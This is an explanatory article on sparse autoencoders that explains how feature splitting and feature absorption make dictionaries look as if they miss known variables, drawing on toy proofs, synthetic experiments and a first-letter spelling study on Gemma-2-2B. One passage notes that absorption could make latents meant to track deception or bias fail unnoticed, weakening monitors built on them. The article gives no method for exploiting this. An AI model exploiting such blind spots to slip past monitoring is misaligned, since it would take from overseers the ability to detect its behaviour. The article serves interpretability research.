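# Feature splitting and feature absorption as causes of apparent misses when scoring sparse autoencoders

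## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder to miss a known variable?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can understand. Each piece is called a latent, and the full set of latents is called a dictionary. A good latent responds to one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script or words that start with S. To test a dictionary, researchers can pick a property whose true value they know for every input and look for a latent that tracks it. When no latent tracks the property well, the dictionary often still holds the information in a form this test doesn't count, so researchers can wrongly conclude that the dictionary has missed the property.

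### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption behind most research on SAEs. Under this hypothesis, a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The vector for a token is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

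A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. But the space holds many more directions that are almost at right angles. Using them for features causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others look slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks and found that, once features are sparse (absent from most inputs), the networks store more features than they have dimensions despite this interference. This is called superposition.

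*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example of why sparsity matters. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

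Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are present at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store all m features and read each one back with a linear formula. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof shows what is possible, and trained models need not come near the limit. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of interpretable features that an SAE extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet as direct evidence of superposition. That inference is somewhat hasty, since the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that such sizes describe the fitted dictionary, not the number of features in the model.

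### What the SAE computes

An SAE takes an activation vector *a* and does two things to it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder first computes one number for each latent, and the function σ (a ReLU or a variant of it) sets most of those numbers to exactly zero. A latent fires when its number is above zero. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. The decoder then adds up the directions of the firing latents, each weighted by its latent's number, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{a}$ of the original vector.

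Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total activity of the latents. Some designs replace the penalty by keeping only the k largest latents on each input. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Dictionaries normally have many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors.

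The SAE receives no labels for variables such as Arabic script or first letters. Training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction from few latents, which does not guarantee that the latents are interpretable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still offer no insight into the model.

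A latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its separate decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent that fires only on the word "short" can therefore add some of the "starts with S" direction when it does. A test based only on when latents fire will miss that contribution.

### Scoring a latent as a yes/no classifier

Ideally, researchers would compare latents with the model's true features, but nobody has a list of those for a language model. They instead use reference variables, which are properties of the input that they can label with certainty, such as the first letter of a word or the position of a piece on a chessboard. In synthetic data, the experimenter builds the activation vectors from chosen directions, so the true features themselves can be the reference variables.

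The score treats a latent as a classifier that predicts "yes" whenever the latent fires. Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, of which 100 start with S. A latent fires on 80 words, and 72 of these start with S.

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 72 out of 80, or 0.90.
- Recall is the share of positive cases that the latent catches: 72 out of 100, or 0.72.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72), which comes to 0.80.

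Accuracy would be a poor measure here. This latent classifies 96.4% of the words correctly, but a latent that never fired would score 90%, because 900 of the words do not start with S. F1 leaves out the cases where the latent correctly does not fire on those words.

We can't tell from the F1 score why the latent missed the 28 words. The dictionary may have no record of their first letter, or a second latent may fire on 20 of the 28 and on nothing else. If we count the two latents together, precision, recall and F1 all come to 0.92. The dictionary stays the same, and the only change is to the credit rule, which determines which latents may count for a variable.

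Bricken and colleagues found a real case of this early on, when they scored one latent against Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. In a random sample of text, the latent did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the". Another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

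### Probes as a yardstick

A score of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing roughly what score was achievable. The standard comparison is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels directly on the model's activation vectors. If the probe identifies the S-words easily and no latent does, the information was available to the SAE. If the probe also does poorly, the model may barely represent the property, and the dictionary is not clearly at fault. In a chess experiment that Shi and colleagues review, linear probes fell below an F1 of 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategy concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts.

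A linear probe can underestimate or overestimate what an SAE should find. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features that share a single dimension, one raising its value and the other lowering it. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on information that is present, and an SAE, whose encoder is nonlinear, might still find it. A probe can also score well on a property the model doesn't use, because even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable. An SAE that misses such a property may have lost nothing that affects the model's output.

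A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only k chosen units, which places it between the single latent and the full probe. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to locate concepts in individual neurons, and tested over 100 properties in seven models. Applied to an SAE, it first selects the k most relevant latents, for instance those whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, and then fits a classifier on those alone. With k = 1 the result is close to the single-latent score, and larger values of k let several latents contribute. Karvonen and colleagues run it with 1, 2 and 5 latents but concentrate on k = 1, since one latent per concept is easiest for a person to read.

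### What can lie behind a low score

At least five different situations can produce a low score.

- The information is missing. This is a true miss, and some true misses are unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build synthetic data from 16,384 features and recommend testing dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it, because they take dictionaries for language models to be narrower than the number of true features as well.
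- Several latents divide the variable among them. This is feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Each is a sensible latent, and each scores badly against "starts with L".
- A more specific latent takes over on some inputs, and the general one falls silent there. This is feature absorption. In the model Gemma-2-2B the same team found a latent with an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S" that does not fire on "short"; a latent for that one word fires in its place and carries the first-letter information.
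- One latent mixes the variable with others that tend to occur alongside it, which happens when a dictionary has too few latents. This is feature hedging. It may also silence latents that ought to fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the latents that fire for two synthetic features separately with those that fire when both are present. With ten true features, the combined input set off few unexpected latents, but some of the expected ones went quiet. Hedging is the paper's suggested explanation, offered as no more than plausible.
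- The labels have a different grain from the model's own features. The researcher labels "French text", say, while the model has a feature for French nouns. The choice of negative examples can blur the grain further. As Gurnee and colleagues observe, a test set of politicians' names and random tokens cannot separate "is a politician" from "is a person".

Precision and recall help somewhat to narrow down the causes of a low score. Gurnee and colleagues interpret low precision with high recall as a sign that a unit either responds to several unrelated things or represents something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower. But splitting, absorption and an overly broad label can all produce high precision with low recall, so a single latent's scores are not enough to distinguish them. In splitting, absorption and some cases of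 mismatched granularity, the miss is only apparent, because the dictionary still carries the information despite the low score.

### Which of these should cost a dictionary points?

A true miss should plainly count against the autoencoder. Whether splitting and absorption should count depends on what the dictionary is for. Absorption does no harm if the aim is to represent the activation vector accurately, since the more specific latent supplies the missing direction, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on a single latent. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting fairly harmless because the parts remain easy to identify. Their concern is absorption, where the latent fails to fire in cases that look arbitrary.

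Bricken and colleagues say that a good decomposition would make it possible, among other things, to monitor a network for a particular feature. Such a monitor can fail unnoticed, because a latent switched off by absorption looks the same as one whose concept is absent. Karvonen and colleagues describe a hypothetical "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the right tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5%. People usually work out what a latent means by inspecting the inputs on which it fires most strongly, which would never reveal these failures. The failures hardly matter for first letters, but Chanin and colleagues are concerned about latents that are supposed to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

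The scores also influence SAE design, because they determine which designs look like improvements. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. It did slightly worse on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but better at detecting concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same pattern in synthetic data, where every feature is a direction by construction. No design they tried recovered the features perfectly, so awkward representations inside language models cannot fully explain low scores. Their F1 scores also depend on the rule that each latent counts only for the feature its decoder direction matches best.

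## How do splitting and absorption arise?

Splitting and absorption both follow from the sparsity penalty. When a broad latent and a narrow one fire on the same input, training can lower the loss by using one latent to represent what both did. The broad latent may then disappear, as in splitting, or remain but fail to fire on some inputs where it should, as in absorption.

### How a broad latent splits

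Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" when they compared their dictionaries of different widths. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

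The three latents together cover roughly what the single one covered. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no obvious rule until the researchers saw that it fired on a fragment that decodes to six spaces in a row, which led them to notice that it responds to base64 strings that encode readable text.

The parts also differ in their effect on the model's output. The digit latent promotes a digit as the next token much less, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. So a split can reflect a distinction that matters for the model's predictions.

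A wider dictionary could keep the broad latent and add narrow ones beside it, but the sparsity penalty favors dropping it. Suppose the activation vectors for base64 letters and base64 digits point in similar but not identical directions. A small dictionary with only one latent for both uses an average direction, which reconstructs each slightly wrong. A wider dictionary can remove that error by keeping the average and adding a correction, so that two latents fire on each token, or by giving letters and digits a direction each, so that only one fires. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

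The same pressure can produce latents that are not parts of a single concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

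Let "blue" and "square" be directions of length 1 at right angles. Two separate latents reconstruct a blue square by each firing at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A single latent that points along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Colour and shape are independent here, so this kind of splitting needs only spare latents, not a hierarchy among the features. Bricken and colleagues had already seen that latents refine in a more complicated pattern than a tree, since latents at one width can both split and merge to form those at the next.

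### Does any width give the right grain?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries would summarise with less specific ones. If that were true, a large enough dictionary would show how many latents a variable like "base64" ought to have, and researchers could score SAEs against that number.

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries approach what they call a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

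Stitching tests a dictionary's completeness by moving latents into it from a larger one. If adding a latent improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, the latent brought new information and is called novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary was already representing that information and now represents it twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent and has to be swapped in for its counterparts. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the method sorts latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity was below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary.

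By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel relative to the smallest. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, reconstruction error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 in the smaller dictionary, but only from 2.23 to 2.52 in the larger one. So small dictionaries lose information, and a low score from one of them can be a true miss. Apparent misses are more likely among reconstruction latents, because there both dictionaries represent similar information at different levels of detail.

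To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It used 2,304 latents to reconstruct 49,152 directions, with about four active for each. It decomposed the direction for "Albert Einstein" into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

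The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decomposition leaves out much of each latent. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries get ever closer to indivisible units. The latent for "Rugby" also has a spelling component, for words starting with R. A latent for one word can therefore carry information about its first letter, as absorption requires, but this alone does not show that a general "starts with R" latent fails to fire on the word.

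Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width yields a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise choosing the width to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and includes none of the largest dictionaries, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the same at any size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with unlimited latents, the best solution gives a separate latent to every ray in the data, where a ray is a distinct direction from a central point along which data points lie. As in the blue-square calculation, whenever two latents fire on one data point, a third that points directly at it reconstructs it with less activity.

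Splitting can stop earlier if the data have few rays, or if the remaining errors are too small to justify another latent under the chosen sparsity penalty. When Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, only four latents fired. An unlimited dictionary would therefore return a tidy set of features only if the model's activations fell on a limited number of rays, which seems unlikely for a language model, where many features combine at varying strengths.

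### The arithmetic of absorption

Absorption requires a general feature and a specific one that never occurs without it, such as "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". Chanin and colleagues prove that a standard SAE can lower its loss by moving the general feature's direction into the specific feature's latent.

In their proof, $f_1$ is the direction of "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction of "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Two latents are responsible for them, with activities $z_1$ and $z_2$. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

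| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (main) | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Latent 2 (absorbing) | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. At δ = 1, the main latent is fully cancelled when "short" is present, and the second latent supplies both directions.

A word such as "snake" starts with S but is not "short", so its activation vector is $f_1$. The main latent computes $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1$. The second term is zero because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular. The other latent computes 0, so the decoder correctly returns $f_1$.

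For the word "short" the activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$. The main latent now computes $1 - \delta$ and the absorbing latent computes 1. The decoder adds up

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is again correct. The share of $f_1$ that the main latent no longer supplies comes from the absorbing latent. A word with neither feature gives a vector of zero, and both latents stay off. There is no fourth case, since "short" always starts with S. The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of δ, and the reconstruction error gives training no reason to choose one value over another.

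The sparsity penalty does differ. On "snake" the total activity is 1 whatever δ is. On "short" it is $(1-\delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$. If "short" turns up with probability $p_{11}$ and other S-words with probability $p_{10}$, the average cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

This falls at a constant rate of $p_{11}$ as δ rises. With $p_{11}$ = 0.05 and $p_{10}$ = 0.20, it drops from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

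The set-up exaggerates how much absorption reduces the penalty, because the decoder column $f_2 + \delta f_1$ gets longer as δ grows. Many SAEs fix every column at length 1, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the columns longer and the activities smaller. With columns of length 1, the absorbing latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to give the same reconstruction. At δ = 1, the total activity on "short" then falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, by the same amount as in the blue square example.

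### What trained SAEs do on toy data

The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss, but training might not produce it. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with four features, represented by orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always at strength 1. Each SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and was trained on 100 million activation vectors.

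When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly with its own latent. The team then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was present, still in 5% of inputs overall, and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 then stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction. Features 2 and 3 remained independent, and their latents still recovered them perfectly.

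In this dictionary, feature 1 accompanies one in five occurrences of feature 0, so the main latent has a recall of 0.80. Its precision is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Yet its decoder direction matches feature 0 exactly, and the dictionary has lost no information about feature 0. Counting the second latent as well would raise F1 to 1. If a general feature had many specific companions, each with its own absorbing latent, its main latent could lose far more recall in the same way.

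Real features do not always appear at the same strength. In a further experiment the strength of feature 0 varied around 1, with a variance of 0.1, while feature 1 still depended on it. Four sample inputs show what the two latents did:

| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | Main latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
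| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. An absorbing latent has one fixed direction, so it always adds the two features in the same proportion, even when their relative strength changes. The main latent fires weakly to correct for this. The numbers in the table are consistent with the absorbing latent always supplying about 0.78 of feature 0 and the main latent supplying the rest, which is 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the true strength is 0.75, the absorbing latent already supplies slightly too much of feature 0, and the main latent stays off because it cannot fire negatively to subtract the excess.

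With a yes/no score and a threshold of zero, the second and third rows are hits and the fourth is a miss, although the feature is clearly present in all three. With a threshold of 0.3, all three would be misses.

Next the team relaxed the hierarchy, so that feature 1 appeared together with feature 0 in 95% of cases and alone in the other 5%. Absorption became weaker but did not disappear. The main latent fired at 1.00 when feature 0 was alone and at 0.67 when both features were present, so about a third of feature 0 had moved into the other latent. When feature 1 appears alone, the absorbing latent still adds some of feature 0, about 0.3 by these figures, which is now a reconstruction error. This error limits absorption, and does so more strongly the more often the specific feature occurs alone. A yes/no score with a threshold of zero would not detect this level of absorption, because the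 main latent still fires on every input where it should.

All these SAEs used the penalty on total activity, usually called an L1 penalty, but absorption also appears without it. A BatchTopK SAE has no penalty term and instead keeps only the largest activities across a batch of inputs, k per input on average. Chanin and colleagues trained one on 12 features at right angles to each other. Feature 0 was present in 40% of inputs. Feature 1 appeared only alongside feature 0, in 60% of those inputs, and the other ten features each appeared in 15% of all inputs. The SAE again showed clear absorption between features 0 and 1.

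The budget explains why. The text gives k as 2 (one caption has 12, almost certainly a slip, since a budget that large would hardly constrain anything). Inputs contain 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the SAE can represent with one latent each. Full absorption removes one firing latent from the 24% of inputs that contain feature 1, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, within the budget. This frees capacity to reconstruct other features. The experiment does not show how much absorption would remain if the budget were comfortably larger than the number of features present.

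### How far the argument reaches

The proof follows the loss along a single path, from δ = 0 to δ = 1, with everything else held fixed. It assumes orthogonal features of equal strength, a perfect hierarchy and no interference from the rest of the dictionary. The loss decreases from the start of the path, so the solution with two clean latents cannot be optimal. But this does not establish that the other end of the path is the global minimum. Chanin and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the SAE learning, or having to use, weights of this form.

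When there are only two features and no bias terms, as in the proof, full absorption gives the lowest total activity possible for a perfect reconstruction. If decoder columns have length 1, the activities that reconstruct a vector must add up to at least that vector's length. The vector for "snake" has length 1 and the vector for "short" has length √2, and the total activities under full absorption equal these lengths.

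A real dictionary is different because "short" occurs in sentences alongside many other features. By the same reasoning, the sparsest dictionary would have one latent for every combination of features that occurs. No dictionary is large enough for that, so some overlaps must remain, and neither argument predicts which ones training will remove.

Dorrell takes a more general approach and derives a condition that any dictionary must meet if no small change can improve it. The analysis leaves out the encoder and lets the activities on each input take whatever values are best. For every pair of latents, the condition compares the angle between their decoder directions with one latent's range of activity while the other is off. If two features are independent, each covers its full range while the other is off, and the condition holds at any angle. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off,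 so its range is zero. The condition then fails at every angle except zero, where the two latents point the same way and are effectively one.

Such a pair is unstable because a small amount of absorption reduces total activity without changing the reconstruction. The "dog" latent can always be lowered slightly on every labrador, since it is on whenever "labrador" is, and tilting the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog" compensates. Total activity then falls by an amount proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. This amount is above zero unless the directions coincide, so the original proof's assumption of right angles is not essential.

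This result is stronger than the earlier one because it rules out the clean parent-and-child pair in every optimal dictionary, but it does not determine what replaces the pair. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they apply to an idealised problem rather than to particular encoders.

They seem to describe at least one real SAE. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of a dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small, some 14 million pairs, and found no pair that broke the condition on the kind of web text used in training or on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. These violations were mostly hierarchies. For example, a latent that fires on French loan words in English text fires very widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent does. The relations between latents therefore depend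 on the text used to test them. Scoring on text unlike the training data may reveal overlaps, or fail to reveal gaps, that would look different on text like the training data.

However, Dorrell cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover the true features if these are extremely sparse and no two of their directions point to the same side. This is compatible with absorption because features that sparse almost never occur together, while a specific feature always occurs with its general parent.

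How well the toy results carry over to crowded activations is less clear. An average input in the four-feature experiment contains 0.4 features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) studies plain L1 dictionaries on synthetic data with about eight features present at once. Its results differ from the toy picture, in which latents line up with single features and fail in specific ways when there is a hierarchy. The difference may come from the density, from the plain SAE design, which lacks the usual tricks for reviving latents that never fire, or from the strict criterion that a latent must match a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The paper calls reconciling the two lines of work an open gap. Until they are reconciled, the toy models are best taken as proof that hierarchy can cause absorption, and as weak evidence about how much of it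 to expect in a language model.

### One phenomenon or two?

Two of the 2026 papers treat splitting and absorption as a single process. In Dorrell's account, both turn a hierarchy into a stable set of mutually exclusive latents. Splitting replaces a "dog" latent with one latent per breed. Absorption gives labradors their own latent and leaves the original "dog" latent to cover all dogs without a latent of their own. On this view, absorption is a form of splitting in which one latent covers whatever the others don't.

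Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, put the two on one scale. Their parameter α measures how much of a concept has moved into a second latent on the inputs where both are relevant. Partial absorption has α below 1, while full absorption and splitting both have α equal to 1. If the concept has strength $z_1$ on such an input and whatever else the second latent represents has strength $z_2$, the total activity is

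$$(1-\alpha)z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}.$$

This equals $z_1 + z_2$ at α = 0 and is smaller for any larger α. A TopK SAE, which limits how many latents fire on an input, also benefits, because at α = 1 it needs one latent instead of two. The paper's formula for the second latent's direction reverses the weights under this reading of α, but that does not affect the comparison of activities. The comparison does require $z_1$ and $z_2$ to keep a constant ratio across inputs, since a latent has only one direction. The experiment with varying strengths shows what happens when the ratio changes.

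Jin and colleagues attribute both problems to SAEs measuring sparsity one input at a time. The loss therefore does not penalize an SAE for representing a concept with one latent on some inputs and a different latent on others. They add a penalty, computed over a whole batch, that rises when latents with similar directions share a concept. This penalty counteracts absorption only when the strength of the general feature relative to the specific one meets a certain condition, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined in a trained SAE. For a typical pair, the penalty starts to counteract absorption once roughly a tenth of the general feature has been absorbed.

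Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, analyze the encoder and treat a concept as a set of inputs. A latent with a ReLU activates only on inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. This helps explain how one latent can have many exceptions. Each absorbed word adds a negative term to the encoder row, as $-\delta f_2$ did for "short", which tilts the boundary but keeps it flat. They also warn that splitting will not always make a dictionary more precise. Hierarchical concepts are hard because the latents have to separate a specific concept from the rest of its parent, and for some arrangements of the data no finite number of latents can do so.

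The unified accounts are convincing about the cause, but splitting and absorption still pose different problems for a person scoring the dictionary. Split parts are usually predictable from the meaning of the variable. For "starts with L", upper and lower case are obvious parts to look for. Even a split that is harder to guess, such as base64 strings that encode text, follows a rule about base64 that a person can find in the examples on which the latent fires. Absorbed exceptions are not predictable from the concept, because they depend on which words happen to have their own latents in the particular dictionary. Nothing about "starts with S" suggests that "short" should be an exception and "snake" should not. A person who inspects the latent for "short" will also find no sign in its examples that it stands in for the letter S as well as representing the word.

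## What did the first-letter spelling studies find?

To find a latent's absorbed exceptions, researchers need a task where they know the right answer for every input. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling, and their work introduced the term "feature absorption." They posted their results in 2024 and presented them at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2025.

### The task

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model and the study's main model, receives "dog" as a single token that doesn't show its spelling, so it has to learn from its training text that the word starts with D. But a researcher can label the first letter of every token with one line of code. Spelling also has the hierarchies that lead to absorption, because "starts with D" covers thousands of tokens, and some of them are common enough to have their own latents.

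Each prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new word. One prompt lists T as the first letter of "tartan" and M as the first letter of "mirth", then leaves the answer for "dog" blank. With ten solved examples, the model got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they grew longer, but it named first letters well for tokens of any length, so it has first-letter information and can use it.

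The team took the activation vector at the word itself ("dog" in this example), before the point where the model has to answer. They trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and tested both the probes and the SAEs on the other 20%. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind that covers every layer of the model at several levels of sparsity. The study used more than 200 of these SAEs, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

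### No latent matches the probe

For each letter, the team picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out. Choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at k = 1 gave nearly identical scores, so the results are not an artifact of the selection method.

No SAE reached the probe's F1. The errors depended heavily on L0. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and roughly 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

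Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an ideal L0 from these averages. When they plotted the letters separately, rare letters such as Z scored best at the lowest L0, while others peaked at around 30 to 50. A dictionary has only one L0, so any value its designer picks will suit some letters better than others.

The probe learns from labels and the SAE does not, but the team considers the comparison fair because it judges a latent only against what it appears to mean. If a person inspects the inputs on which a latent fires and concludes that it stands for "starts with S", it should fire on words that start with S.

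They also tested whether the model uses these latents. For a given word, they switched off the latent for its true first letter and set the latent for a random other letter to the strength it usually has on words starting with that letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this moved a substantial share of the model's confidence to the new letter on average. The edit worked better with narrower dictionaries and at an L0 between 75 and 150. The effect varied widely between tokens, and some switched completely while others did not change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern if other latents encode the first letters of the unaffected tokens, but the experiment did not test this.

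### The case of "short"

The "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short" (F1 0.81) is latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent of many public SAEs, lists the ten next tokens this latent promotes most. All ten begin with S, including "SPS" and "Snyder". But the site's automatic label, written by GPT-4o-mini, is "references to specific theories or methods in a scientific context", so anyone searching the labels for a spelling latent would have missed this one.

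In a test prompt full of words starting with S, latent 6510 fired on every such word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" (such as "SHORT"), fired there instead. This alone does not show that latent 1085 has taken over representing the first letter, because a latent for "short" would fire on that word anyway. The dictionary might not represent the first letter of "short" at all.

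The decoder directions give the first piece of evidence. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.12 is not negligible. The main latent's similarity is about five times as high, but latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent fires, presumably on other S-words, since the main latent is silent on "short". A latent adds its strength times its similarity along the probe direction, so "short" receives about as much of the S direction as any other S-word.

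The second piece of evidence comes from ablation, which means setting a latent's activity to zero and measuring what happens to the model's answer. The measure is

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l],$$

where $g[y]$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for the correct letter $y$ and the sum runs over the other 25 letters. The team also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE changes nothing until they alter a latent. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect of even 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 6 makes the correct letter about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong one.

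But latent 1085 presumably carries much other information about the word "short", and removing all of it might disrupt the model's answer for reasons unrelated to spelling. So the team removed only the component along the probe direction from latent 1085's contribution and then repeated the ablation. The large effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the latent's small S component. The miss on "short" is only apparent, because the dictionary still represents the letter and the model still uses it.

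### Counting splits

The two latents that split "starts with L" by case come from a dictionary for layer 0 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 covers the lowercase tokens, including pieces from the middle or end of a word, such as the "li" in "Søli". Latent 7657 covers the capitals, as in "LIFT" and "Louise".

To find such cases automatically, the team trained k-sparse probes on the latents for each letter, raising k from 1 to 15. They counted a split whenever going from k to k + 1 latents raised F1 by more than 0.03, and they report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. For L, F1 rose by about 0.08 from one latent to two, and by less than 0.01 at each step after that. For N, no step added as much as 0.01. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical design, uses the same test and threshold, and also requires a latent to have an F1 above 0.4 to count as representing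 a letter.

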